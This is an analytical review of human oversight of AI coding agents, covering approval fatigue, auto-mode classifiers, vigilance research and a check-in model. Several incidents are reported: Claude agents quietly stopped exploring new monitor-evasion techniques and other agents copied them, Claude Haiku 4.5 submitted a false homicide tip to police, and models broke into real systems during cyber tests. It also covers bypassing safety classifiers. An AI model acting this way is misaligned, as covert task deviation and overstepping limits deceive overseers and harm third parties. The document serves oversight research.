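The experiment also measured approval fatigue. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate didn't change. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the two figures come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is.

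Even the early testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, which fatigue from the session can't explain. Some may not have understood the command, some may have been used to clicking "yes" in their ordinary work, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A rest or a change of reviewer would not have solved any of these problems.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

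If a reviewer's attention falls with every prompt, a system that asks for approval less often could catch more malicious actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with a model of a reviewer who tires. One guard sends the reviewer five actions, and another sends hundreds, with the malicious one late in the sequence. Only the second guard lets the malicious action through, even though it involves the person more.

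Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how good the filter would have to be. A tired reviewer who sees every dangerous command catches 5% of them, while a fresh reviewer catches 17% of those that the filter passes on. The fresh reviewer would match the tired one if the filter passed on about 30% of the dangerous commands, since 30% of 17% is about 5%. Almost any reasonable filter could do that, but 5% is a very low standard, and the estimate assumes that the prompts caused the whole decline from 17% to 5%.

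Yan (2026) tested automated approval in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven oversteps, of which they blocked 53.9%. Removing almost half the prompts didn't make people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

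People in this study also caught a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so participants had good reason to keep looking. A developer supervising a coding agent reviews technical commands over long sessions, and very few of the actions are worth refusing. The 13.6% is best read as a result for those conditions, not as a limit on what people can do.

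### Permission prompts and plans

Proponents also argue that people should judge plans and results. Anthropic's main evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts.

When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can by default approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. A plan describes the aim of the work in ordinary language, which a permission prompt rarely does.

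People do engage with plans, but how often they reject them doesn't show how often they catch dangerous steps. A developer may reject a plan because it leaves out a feature, uses the wrong library or reads badly, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command does. Nobody has yet repeated the 1,053-tester experiment with plans by hiding a dangerous step in one and counting how many people notice.

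Two findings suggest that the result will be mixed. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts mostly adopted the option their agent favoured, even though the choice was theirs. Yan's third group set standing rules for kinds of action before the day began, and blocked only about 40% of the oversteps. Deciding earlier, and about more actions at once, didn't make people stricter. The evidence for taking people off permission prompts is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they will do well at the work they get instead.

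Vendors are also starting to automate the review of results. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* lets Claude review pull requests, handle fixes and apply a team's approval policy. A team that uses it for most changes will approve the policy and read only some of the code.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

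At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap remained at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but auto mode was still optional in May and June, so Anthropic had no control over who used it. Developers may have kept manual approval for the work that worried them most, such as changes to live systems, which can do more damage under any kind of review. Or the developers who chose auto mode may have been more experienced.

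The percentages also depend on what the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode or their share of all sessions.

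Using a model as the grader is another problem, because it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier. The classifier would let those cases through and the statistics would omit them, making auto mode look safer than it is. Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and having people grade a sample of the sessions.

### Who ran the tests, and on whom

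Anthropic designed the experiment and sells the product that performed best in it. The article announcing the results also promotes auto mode to customers and says that teams using it ship about 25% more pull requests. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and outside companies attacked the classifier, but Anthropic paid for all of it.

Some of these tests found weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. Its miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, which is better evidence because Anthropic could not have prepared for that set.

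Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Outside researchers, including Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Shall We Approve?*, have reported ways to get past the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security either, and that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

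Developers who answer hundreds of prompts a day are unlikely to catch as many commands as auto mode, even when their own databases are at risk. They would surely look harder than the testers, who had no stake in the code, so the real human catch rate may be well above 13.6%. But auto mode caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did, so developers would have to be several times as attentive to match it. People with a stake in the code also switch the prompts off, according to the settings data.

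### The commands that still get through

Auto mode allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic says that any defence of this kind will miss some. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions over a few months and the classifier has an independent 89% chance of catching each one, there is about a 69% chance that at least one gets through.

The testers let through 910 commands and auto mode let through 116, almost eight times fewer, but this comparison assumes the same number of attempts. Auto mode exists so that people can run more agents and leave them running for longer. If agents on auto mode attempted eight times as many dangerous actions as agents under manual approval, roughly the same number would get through. Agents may also behave better as models improve, which would lower the total. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions doesn't show whether the total would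 rise or fall, because it counts harm per flagged session, not per developer or per month.

Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who approves each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment in which people caught 13.6%, because the testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, whereas a change to a production system is rare and the developer can prepare for it. Auto mode makes the same distinction by default, since its classifier blocks production deployments unless the user has specifically authorised them. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that people read rare and serious requests carefully, and the only evidence for that so far is developers' own accounts of what they do.

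Willison prefers to limit what the agent can reach, so that the remaining misses by a person or a classifier do less damage. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Codex builds such a limit into its sandbox, and Denicola's disposable virtual machine limits access without any reviewer. These limits don't help when the task requires access to something valuable, such as a customer database, so the developer still has to decide who checks the command in those cases.

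## The case that supervising agents wears down the supervisor

The developer who has to check the remaining commands may have spent the day watching an agent instead of writing code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this "oversight degrades the overseer", making the developer worse at checking.

The argument is that people who only watch an agent do work they used to do themselves lose track of the current state of the work and, over a longer period, lose the skill to do it. They then begin to judge the agent's proposals by whether they look right, and approve most of them out of habit. If a company trains new models on those approvals, it may end up rewarding agents for work that is easy to approve. The next supervisor would then face a more persuasive agent and be less able to question it.

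Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment. They base their claims about awareness and skill mostly on older research into cockpits and control rooms and on newer studies of chatbots. Their claim that people approve by habit has direct evidence from AI agents. The effect on training is a prediction, which they call "potential". They still want people to supervise agents, but want developers and employers to take the supervisor's attention as seriously as the agent's abilities.

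### Watching instead of doing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. Designers who saw the operator as unreliable automated as much as they could and left the rest to the operator, which often included emergencies.

According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who answers a permission prompt on a phone within two minutes has not had that preparation.

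Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in 1995 by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that recommends decisions), which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working through the information themselves and were only taking it in.

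Automation can also hide a growing fault. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A coding agent could similarly hide a fault by repeatedly working around a broken component without mentioning it.

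But this doesn't mean people should do more by hand. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before they reached the centre, with the work split between person and computer in ten different ways. The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also proposed strategies. They overlooked the most boxes when they had no help.

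In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) call the earlier findings "somewhat mixed". In their own experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, either by hand or with one of three aids. One aid diagnosed faults, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. The aids improved performance and lowered students' reported workload. Only students who had used the most automated aid struggled when they had to go back to manual control. That aid is also the closest of the three to a coding agent, although an agent on auto-approve doesn't wait for confirmation.

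A supervisor can usually stop a coding agent, unlike an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. A developer who has lost track of an agent can pause it and spend half an hour reading the diff, so recovering takes time but losing track needn't cause an accident. This only works if the developer realises they have lost track and is willing to spend the half hour. It doesn't help if the agent has already changed a live system.

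### Losing the skill to judge the work

Skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and that this shows during a fault, when the job needs more skill than usual. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors had not, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that practice.

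The same may happen in software. Today's senior developers learned by writing code and fixing it when it broke, but a beginner who starts with agents may get much less of that practice. Anthropic found that experts rescued troubled sessions more often than novices, which is weak evidence that this experience matters.

There is less evidence that supervising agents causes skills to fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings of people writing essays, which showed less connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. But the essay writers weren't supervising agents, and less connectivity while using a model doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write without one.

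Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with developers who oversee coding agents. These developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. This evidence does concern agents, but it may show only that the developers didn't know that particular code, which they could remedy by reading it. To test whether the skill itself fades, researchers could have developers debug unfamiliar code without an agent before and after six months of supervising, and compare them with developers who had kept writing their own code.

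Supervising also exercises some skills. In Anthropic's data, people made most of the planning decisions and few of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A developer who works this way might get better at describing a task and worse at spotting a subtle mistake in the code. The loss would matter more than the gain if the agent's remaining errors are mostly subtle.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. This practice takes working time, which an employer who bought agents to save developers' time may be reluctant to give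 up.

### Approving out of habit

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers is further evidence of careless approval.

People did the same with older automation. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants acted on an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of them hadn't fully checked the diagnosis, although the information was available. People who had never seen the aid fail checked less.

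These results don't establish that supervising wore people down until they approved by habit. Anthropic's testers were already approving most of the dangerous commands early in a session. In the life-support experiment, students relied too readily on the aid whether it did a little of the work or nearly all of it. People may put less effort into checking anything that is usually right. If so, a rested and skilled supervisor would also approve too much, and protecting people's skills and rest would help less than Mitchell and colleagues expect.

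### When approvals become training data

Supervisor fatigue is predicted to affect training by changing what supervisors reward. Suppose an agent can describe the same risky plan in two ways: a full version that mentions it will delete a database table, and a short version that leaves this out. An attentive supervisor approves the full version 60% of the time and the short one 40% of the time, because they ask what is missing. A tired supervisor also approves the full version 60% of the time, because they still notice the word "delete", but approves the short one 95% of the time. If a company treats approval as a sign of success in training, the attentive supervisor's decisions train the agent to disclose risks, while the tired supervisor's decisions train it to omit them.

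A supervisor who approves everything has no such effect, because both versions get the same score. An agent would therefore learn little from permission prompts, since users approve nearly all of them. Users reject plans far more often, so their decisions about plans would influence training more, whether that helped or harmed the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues note that companies commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how users behave. Their closest evidence is research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, which found that people preferred and trusted the more sycophantic models. If supervisors respond to agents in the same way, training on their approvals could produce confident summaries that leave out the awkward parts. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any company's agent has changed in this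 way.

Companies are also moving towards training on feedback from other AI models, which Mitchell and colleagues see as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. This shift would also weaken the effect they predict, because tired people's approvals would count for less. Mitchell and colleagues want companies that do use approvals to check them against an independent measure of how well people are supervising.

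### The survey on "brain fry"

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about their use of AI. They defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or slower decisions. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

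Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a high level of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

The survey supports the view that checking AI output is tiring, but it doesn't show that agents are more tiring to work with than chatbots, and agents might be less tiring. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the contrasting example is an agent that completes administrative tasks. A worker whose agent needs little checking could therefore count as having low oversight.

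The survey also can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with difficult, high-stakes jobs probably have to check AI output more closely, and they may be more tired anyway. To answer the question about brain fry, respondents had to identify the cause of their own tiredness, which is hard. Among those who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others, but an unhappy employee may also be quicker to blame the tools. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

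### Eight tutors over three months

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw a chat assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Alongside teaching and grading, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

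The tutors mostly found the workload manageable and felt free to do the task in their own way. But they disliked the repetition, and described the work as "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. For most of the study they didn't, because the lecturer wanted to assess the comments' quality before letting them affect students. The researchers used the comments once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions.

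Between weeks five and nine, only one tutor reported feeling more capable, and some felt less capable, although people usually feel more capable as they practise. After the revision, which came with several interface changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. Because the changes came together and there were so few tutors, nobody can say which change helped.

The tutors' experience supports only part of the argument. Their motivation suffered even though the workload was light, and one complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". But Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it isn't clear whether bored tutors were worse supervisors. The tutors also read only five conversations a week, far less than a developer reads when supervising agents all day.

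Developers also differ from the tutors in that they can see a coding agent's next step change within seconds of correcting it. This should spare them much of the tutors' uncertainty, though not the repetition. An employee who reviews agents' logs for a large company is more like the tutors, and may never learn whether a report led to anything.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had judged the same behaviour differently in two conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't settle this, and that someone responsible for the system has to set a standard. Without one, a supervisor can work hard and still not know whether they are doing the job well.

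### Staying reachable after work

The tutors could read the conversations when it suited them. Faas and colleagues consider this an advantage of reviewing work afterwards, because supervisors avoid the time pressure of a running system. A developer who can reach a running agent by phone loses some of that advantage, since the agent may be waiting for an answer.

Rogelberg describes an eight-month study that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led at a 200-person US technology company. AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout, and weakened the boundary between work and the rest of their lives. The researchers suggested keeping AI work to a set block of the day, which would rule out checking an agent over dinner and again before bed.

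A phone might also help people rest. A developer who sees on the lock screen that the agent has finished can stop thinking about it, and one who answers a question from the sofa doesn't have to go back to the desk. The strain probably comes from having to stay ready. If an agent could ask something at any point in the evening, the developer may keep part of their attention on the phone even when no question comes, so the number of notifications wouldn't measure the strain.

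The agent's settings affect how ready the developer has to be. Under the 60-second limit that Alders criticised, a developer who put the phone away could miss a prompt. A prompt that stays open until morning lets the developer sleep, though the agent sits idle in the meantime. Axios reports that some employers measure AI use in performance reviews, and their employees may not feel free to leave an agent waiting.

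Neither the tutors' experience nor the Berkeley findings show how supervising agents by phone affects people's rest. To test this, researchers could have the same developers leave agents running overnight, with phone access on some evenings and without it on others. The researchers would record how well the developers slept and how many of the agents' errors they caught the next day.

### Whether people, tools or fewer prompts will solve it

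Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise while the work is under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

There is some evidence that people adapt to failures. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did, so a developer whose agent has once deleted the wrong files will probably check more carefully for a while. But people also adapt to reliability. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time. As agents improve, their supervisors will see fewer failures and have less reason to keep checking. Checking less is sensible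 when mistakes are rare and minor, but dangerous when a rare mistake could do serious harm.

Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree with another reply, that better tools will be enough. Several of their proposals are tools, but a tired person may not read a better explanation any more carefully than a worse one, and a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. An interface also can't shorten the working day or give a supervisor expertise they lack. They therefore also want employers to change how they organise the work, for example through breaks and shifts.

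Supporters of automated review reply that fewer prompts would remove the strain. They are probably right about the tedium of answering hundreds of nearly identical requests. But a developer who answers fewer prompts also has less contact with the work, and Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. The developer would then have less background for the few decisions that still need their input.

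How much a developer loses by handing approval prompts to an automated reviewer depends on whether the prompts were keeping them informed. Bainbridge noted that some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Developers can similarly approve commands without reading them, and those who do lose very little by handing over the prompts. They would better maintain their knowledge of the code by using some of the time they save to write part of it themselves.

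## Whether checking more often catches more

A developer who spends part of the day writing code has less time to check on the agent, so the value of each check matters. Supporters of constant access expect more checks to catch more mistakes, while Mitchell and colleagues expect constant oversight to make the person doing it less alert. Both could be right, because how quickly someone notices a mistake depends on both how often they check and how likely each check is to reveal it.

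### A model of check-ins

Suppose an agent makes an error at a random moment and the supervisor checks in every T minutes. On average, the first check-in after the error comes T/2 minutes later. If the supervisor has a probability p of noticing the error at each check-in, they need 1/p check-ins on average, and each one after the first adds another T minutes. The average detection delay is therefore:

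T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A developer who glances at the lock screen every 10 minutes might have a 20% chance of noticing an existing error each time. Their average delay in finding an error would be 10 × (5 − 0.5), or 45 minutes. Another developer who reads the diff and the recent trace every 30 minutes might have an 80% chance each time. Their average delay would be 30 × (1.25 − 0.5), or 22.5 minutes, half as long even though they check a third as often.

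The two developers differ more in the worst cases than on average. An hour after the error, the first has checked six times and still has a 26% chance of having missed it, while the second has checked only twice and has a 4% chance.

These probabilities are invented, and with other numbers the frequent glances would work better. If p didn't change, checking more often would always help, because the delay is proportional to T. The second developer could shorten the delay by checking every 15 minutes instead of every 30, as long as p stayed above 50%. The first developer's glances would do as well as the careful looks if p rose from 20% to about 36%.

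The formula also assumes evenly spaced check-ins. If a person looks at random moments with the same average gap, the average delay rises to T/p, which is 50 minutes for the glances and 37.5 minutes for the careful looks. This is because random checking leaves some long gaps, and an error is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. Phones make uneven checking easy, and someone who looks four times while waiting for a train and then not at all during a two-hour dinner would catch errors sooner, on average, by using a timer.

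### What each look costs

The careful developer in the example also spends more time reading. If a glance takes 30 seconds and a careful look takes five minutes, they read for 10 minutes an hour, compared with three for the developer who glances. If the developer who glances also read for 10 minutes an hour, they could check every three minutes and their average delay would fall to 13.5 minutes, so frequent glances are better if reading time is the only consideration.

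This changes if the developer needs two minutes after each look, long or short, to get back to their other work. The careful looks now take up 14 minutes an hour. In the same 14 minutes, the other developer can fit in fewer than six glances, and the average delay is about 48 minutes. With these numbers, the careful looks are better whenever getting back to work takes more than 24 seconds.

Programmers often need longer than that after a break. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmer started editing code within a minute of coming back in only about a tenth of the sessions. Most first moved around the code to rebuild their understanding of it. But a programmer returning from a meeting has more to rebuild than one who has glanced at a phone, so the figure probably overstates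 the delay after a glance.

Even very short interruptions can cause mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 people carry out a series of steps in a fixed order on a computer, and sometimes interrupted them by making them type a few characters. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in the sequence, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. The task was artificial and had few cues to help people find their place, whereas a programmer who is interrupted while writing a function can still see the unfinished code on the screen.

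People can also make up the time they lose to interruptions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of emails. Those they interrupted finished sooner than those they left alone, with no measurable loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. A manager who measured only output would conclude that the interruptions did no harm.

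Waiting longer between checks also makes each check harder. After 30 minutes, the supervisor has about three times as much of the trace to read as after 10, and remembers less of what came before. Someone who checks every four hours may therefore need far more than five minutes per check to keep p at 80%. The best interval is probably long enough to finish a piece of other work but short enough that the supervisor can still read everything new, and it will vary with the agent's speed and the task.

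### When another look doesn't help

The model assumes that an error stays visible until someone notices it, but on a phone it may disappear sooner. For example, a mistake on the default branch disappears from Claude Code's diff pane once the agent commits it. If an error stays visible for only 30 minutes, three glances have a 49% chance of catching it, while a single careful look still has an 80% chance. Once the error is no longer visible, the supervisor has to find it through its consequences.

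The model also assumes that each look is an independent chance to notice the error. Suppose half of an agent's errors affect what the lock screen displays, and each glance has a 40% chance of catching such an error. The other half don't affect the display. The average chance is 20%, as in the first example, so the formula again gives a delay of 45 minutes. But the developer finds half the errors after an average of 20 minutes and never finds the rest, no matter how often they glance.

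Some errors become easier to see over time. A wrong assumption about a database may leave no sign for an hour and then cause a dozen tests to fail. Checking more often during that hour achieves little, and a supervisor who waits for the tests loses only the work done in the meantime, unless the agent did something irreversible.

A supervisor who misses an error in one check will usually miss it again a second later, because the two checks are nearly identical. The formula doesn't account for this, so its delay falls to zero as T approaches zero, which would make uninterrupted watching perfect.

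### How long people can keep watching

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) measured how well people detect signals during constant watching. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance.

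The decline in attention over time is smaller than commonly thought. If a supervisor's chance of noticing an error at each check-in fell from 85% to 73%, roughly as in Mackworth's experiment, the average delay in noticing it would rise by less than a third. Switching from careful looks to glances at the same interval would multiply the delay by six. What the supervisor looks at may therefore matter more than how long they have been looking. However, Mackworth's participants knew exactly what a signal looked like, whereas a supervisor of a coding agent may not recognise an error even while reading it.

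Later researchers mostly kept the finding but attributed the lapses in attention to the effort of watching rather than to boredom. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed studies in which people rated monitoring tasks as demanding and felt more strained afterwards. If they are right, a developer who watches the agent's window all afternoon is using up attention even when nothing happens.

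Frequent checking may also lower p because fewer of the checks turn anything up. Suppose an agent makes two errors in an eight-hour day. At most one check in eight will reveal a new error if the supervisor checks every 30 minutes, and at most one in 24 if the supervisor checks every 10 minutes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by having volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

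Part of that effect came from hasty answers. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response in a similar search, most of the extra misses disappeared (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). This is encouraging for check-ins, because a supervisor can scroll back and look again, but less so for permission prompts, because the agent acts as soon as the person approves.

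All these experiments used simple pictures or dials, but supervising an agent mostly means reading. The results make it plausible that p falls as people watch longer and look more often, but we can't tell from them how much it falls for someone reading a diff.

### Three days without opening the notebook

In one recent case, people who were following a group of agents still missed what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the case among the company's own safety failures, and the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes it in detail.

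Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. The agents worked on their own, shared a notebook, and submitted datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

One agent became uneasy because its task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone thought progress was too slow, opened the notebook and found that several agents had stopped looking for new techniques.

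Checking the scores more often would not have helped, because an agent that refines old techniques still produces datasets that score well. In the model, p was close to zero for anyone looking at the scores. The explanation was in the notebook, in plain words. If someone had read the notebook once a day with an 80% chance of noticing the entry, the average delay would have been 18 hours.

A daily reading would have worked only because the agent wrote its decision down. According to the commentary, Anthropic's team worried that such a problem would be much harder to trace if agents stopped recording their reasons in shared text. The person who finally opened the notebook did so because the results didn't match their expectations. Comparing results with expectations would still work if the agent didn't record its reasons, but it requires someone who knows the research well enough to judge how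 fast it should go.

Another remedy is for the agent to tell the researchers directly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Claude had understandable reasons to hesitate over the task and needs the freedom to refuse openly. On this view, the three days were mainly a failure of process. A message from the first agent would have reached the researchers before the other agents followed its example, without anyone having to monitor them.

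The same Anthropic report describes a longer gap in monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to catch dangerous biology requests didn't run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the models. The conversations involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the records of what the classifier would have flagged. Someone who checked for alerts every hour would have seen none, the same result as if the classifier had been working and nobody had asked anything dangerous.

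### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the page did not describe a suspect.

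As part of an automated test, Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

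Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026) and published an account two days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never sent to an investigator (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

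Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the outcome, but partly because the spam filter stopped the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, the 72 days would have mattered much more.

Phone access could have prevented the tip only if someone had been watching that run late on a Saturday night and had stopped it before the model submitted the form. The form was short and probably took the model seconds to fill in. Regular check-ins afterwards could have shortened the 72 days, and Anthropic could then have warned the police sooner. No kind of access to the agent would have shortened the last nine days, because Anthropic already knew about the tip by then.

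Even daily checks might have taken months to reach the right log. If a test produces 10,000 runs and a person reads 50 a day in random order, they will need 100 days on average to reach the one with the false tip. A program could first pick out every run in which the model submitted a form to an outside website, since those runs could have affected someone outside the company. If there are 100 of these, the person can read them all in two days at the same pace.

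Anthropic could have prevented the tip by requiring approval for every form or blocking all submissions. A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Fortune reports another case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. After these incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

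### Looking again in the same place

Detection can be slow even when a run lasts many hours. Anthropic reported in an incident assessment that Claude models broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests, in runs that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A person who checked every half hour would have had about 20 chances to notice even in the shortest run.

Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to thezvi, it began that review only after similar events at OpenAI. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for outside investigators, and they included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

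Repeating the July search every week would still have missed the January incident if each search had left out the same transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These cases are a biased sample. They became public because people took a long time to notice them, whereas a developer who glances at a phone and stops an agent within a minute has no reason to publish a report. The cases can't show that frequent checks are useless in general, but they do show that frequent checks can fail even when the people checking aren't tired, because the evidence is somewhere they aren't looking.

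A company could plant errors to measure how often its supervisors look in the right place. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending known violations through automated filters to confirm that they still work. Airports test human screeners in the same way, by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. For a coding agent, the company would plant a harmless mistake in the diff or the trace and record how many check-ins passed before the supervisor reported it. This gives a direct estimate of p, and it makes errors less rare, which may keep supervisors more attentive. However, the tests take up supervisors' time, and supervisors may become good at spotting planted mistakes but not real ones.

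### An experiment on frequency and evidence

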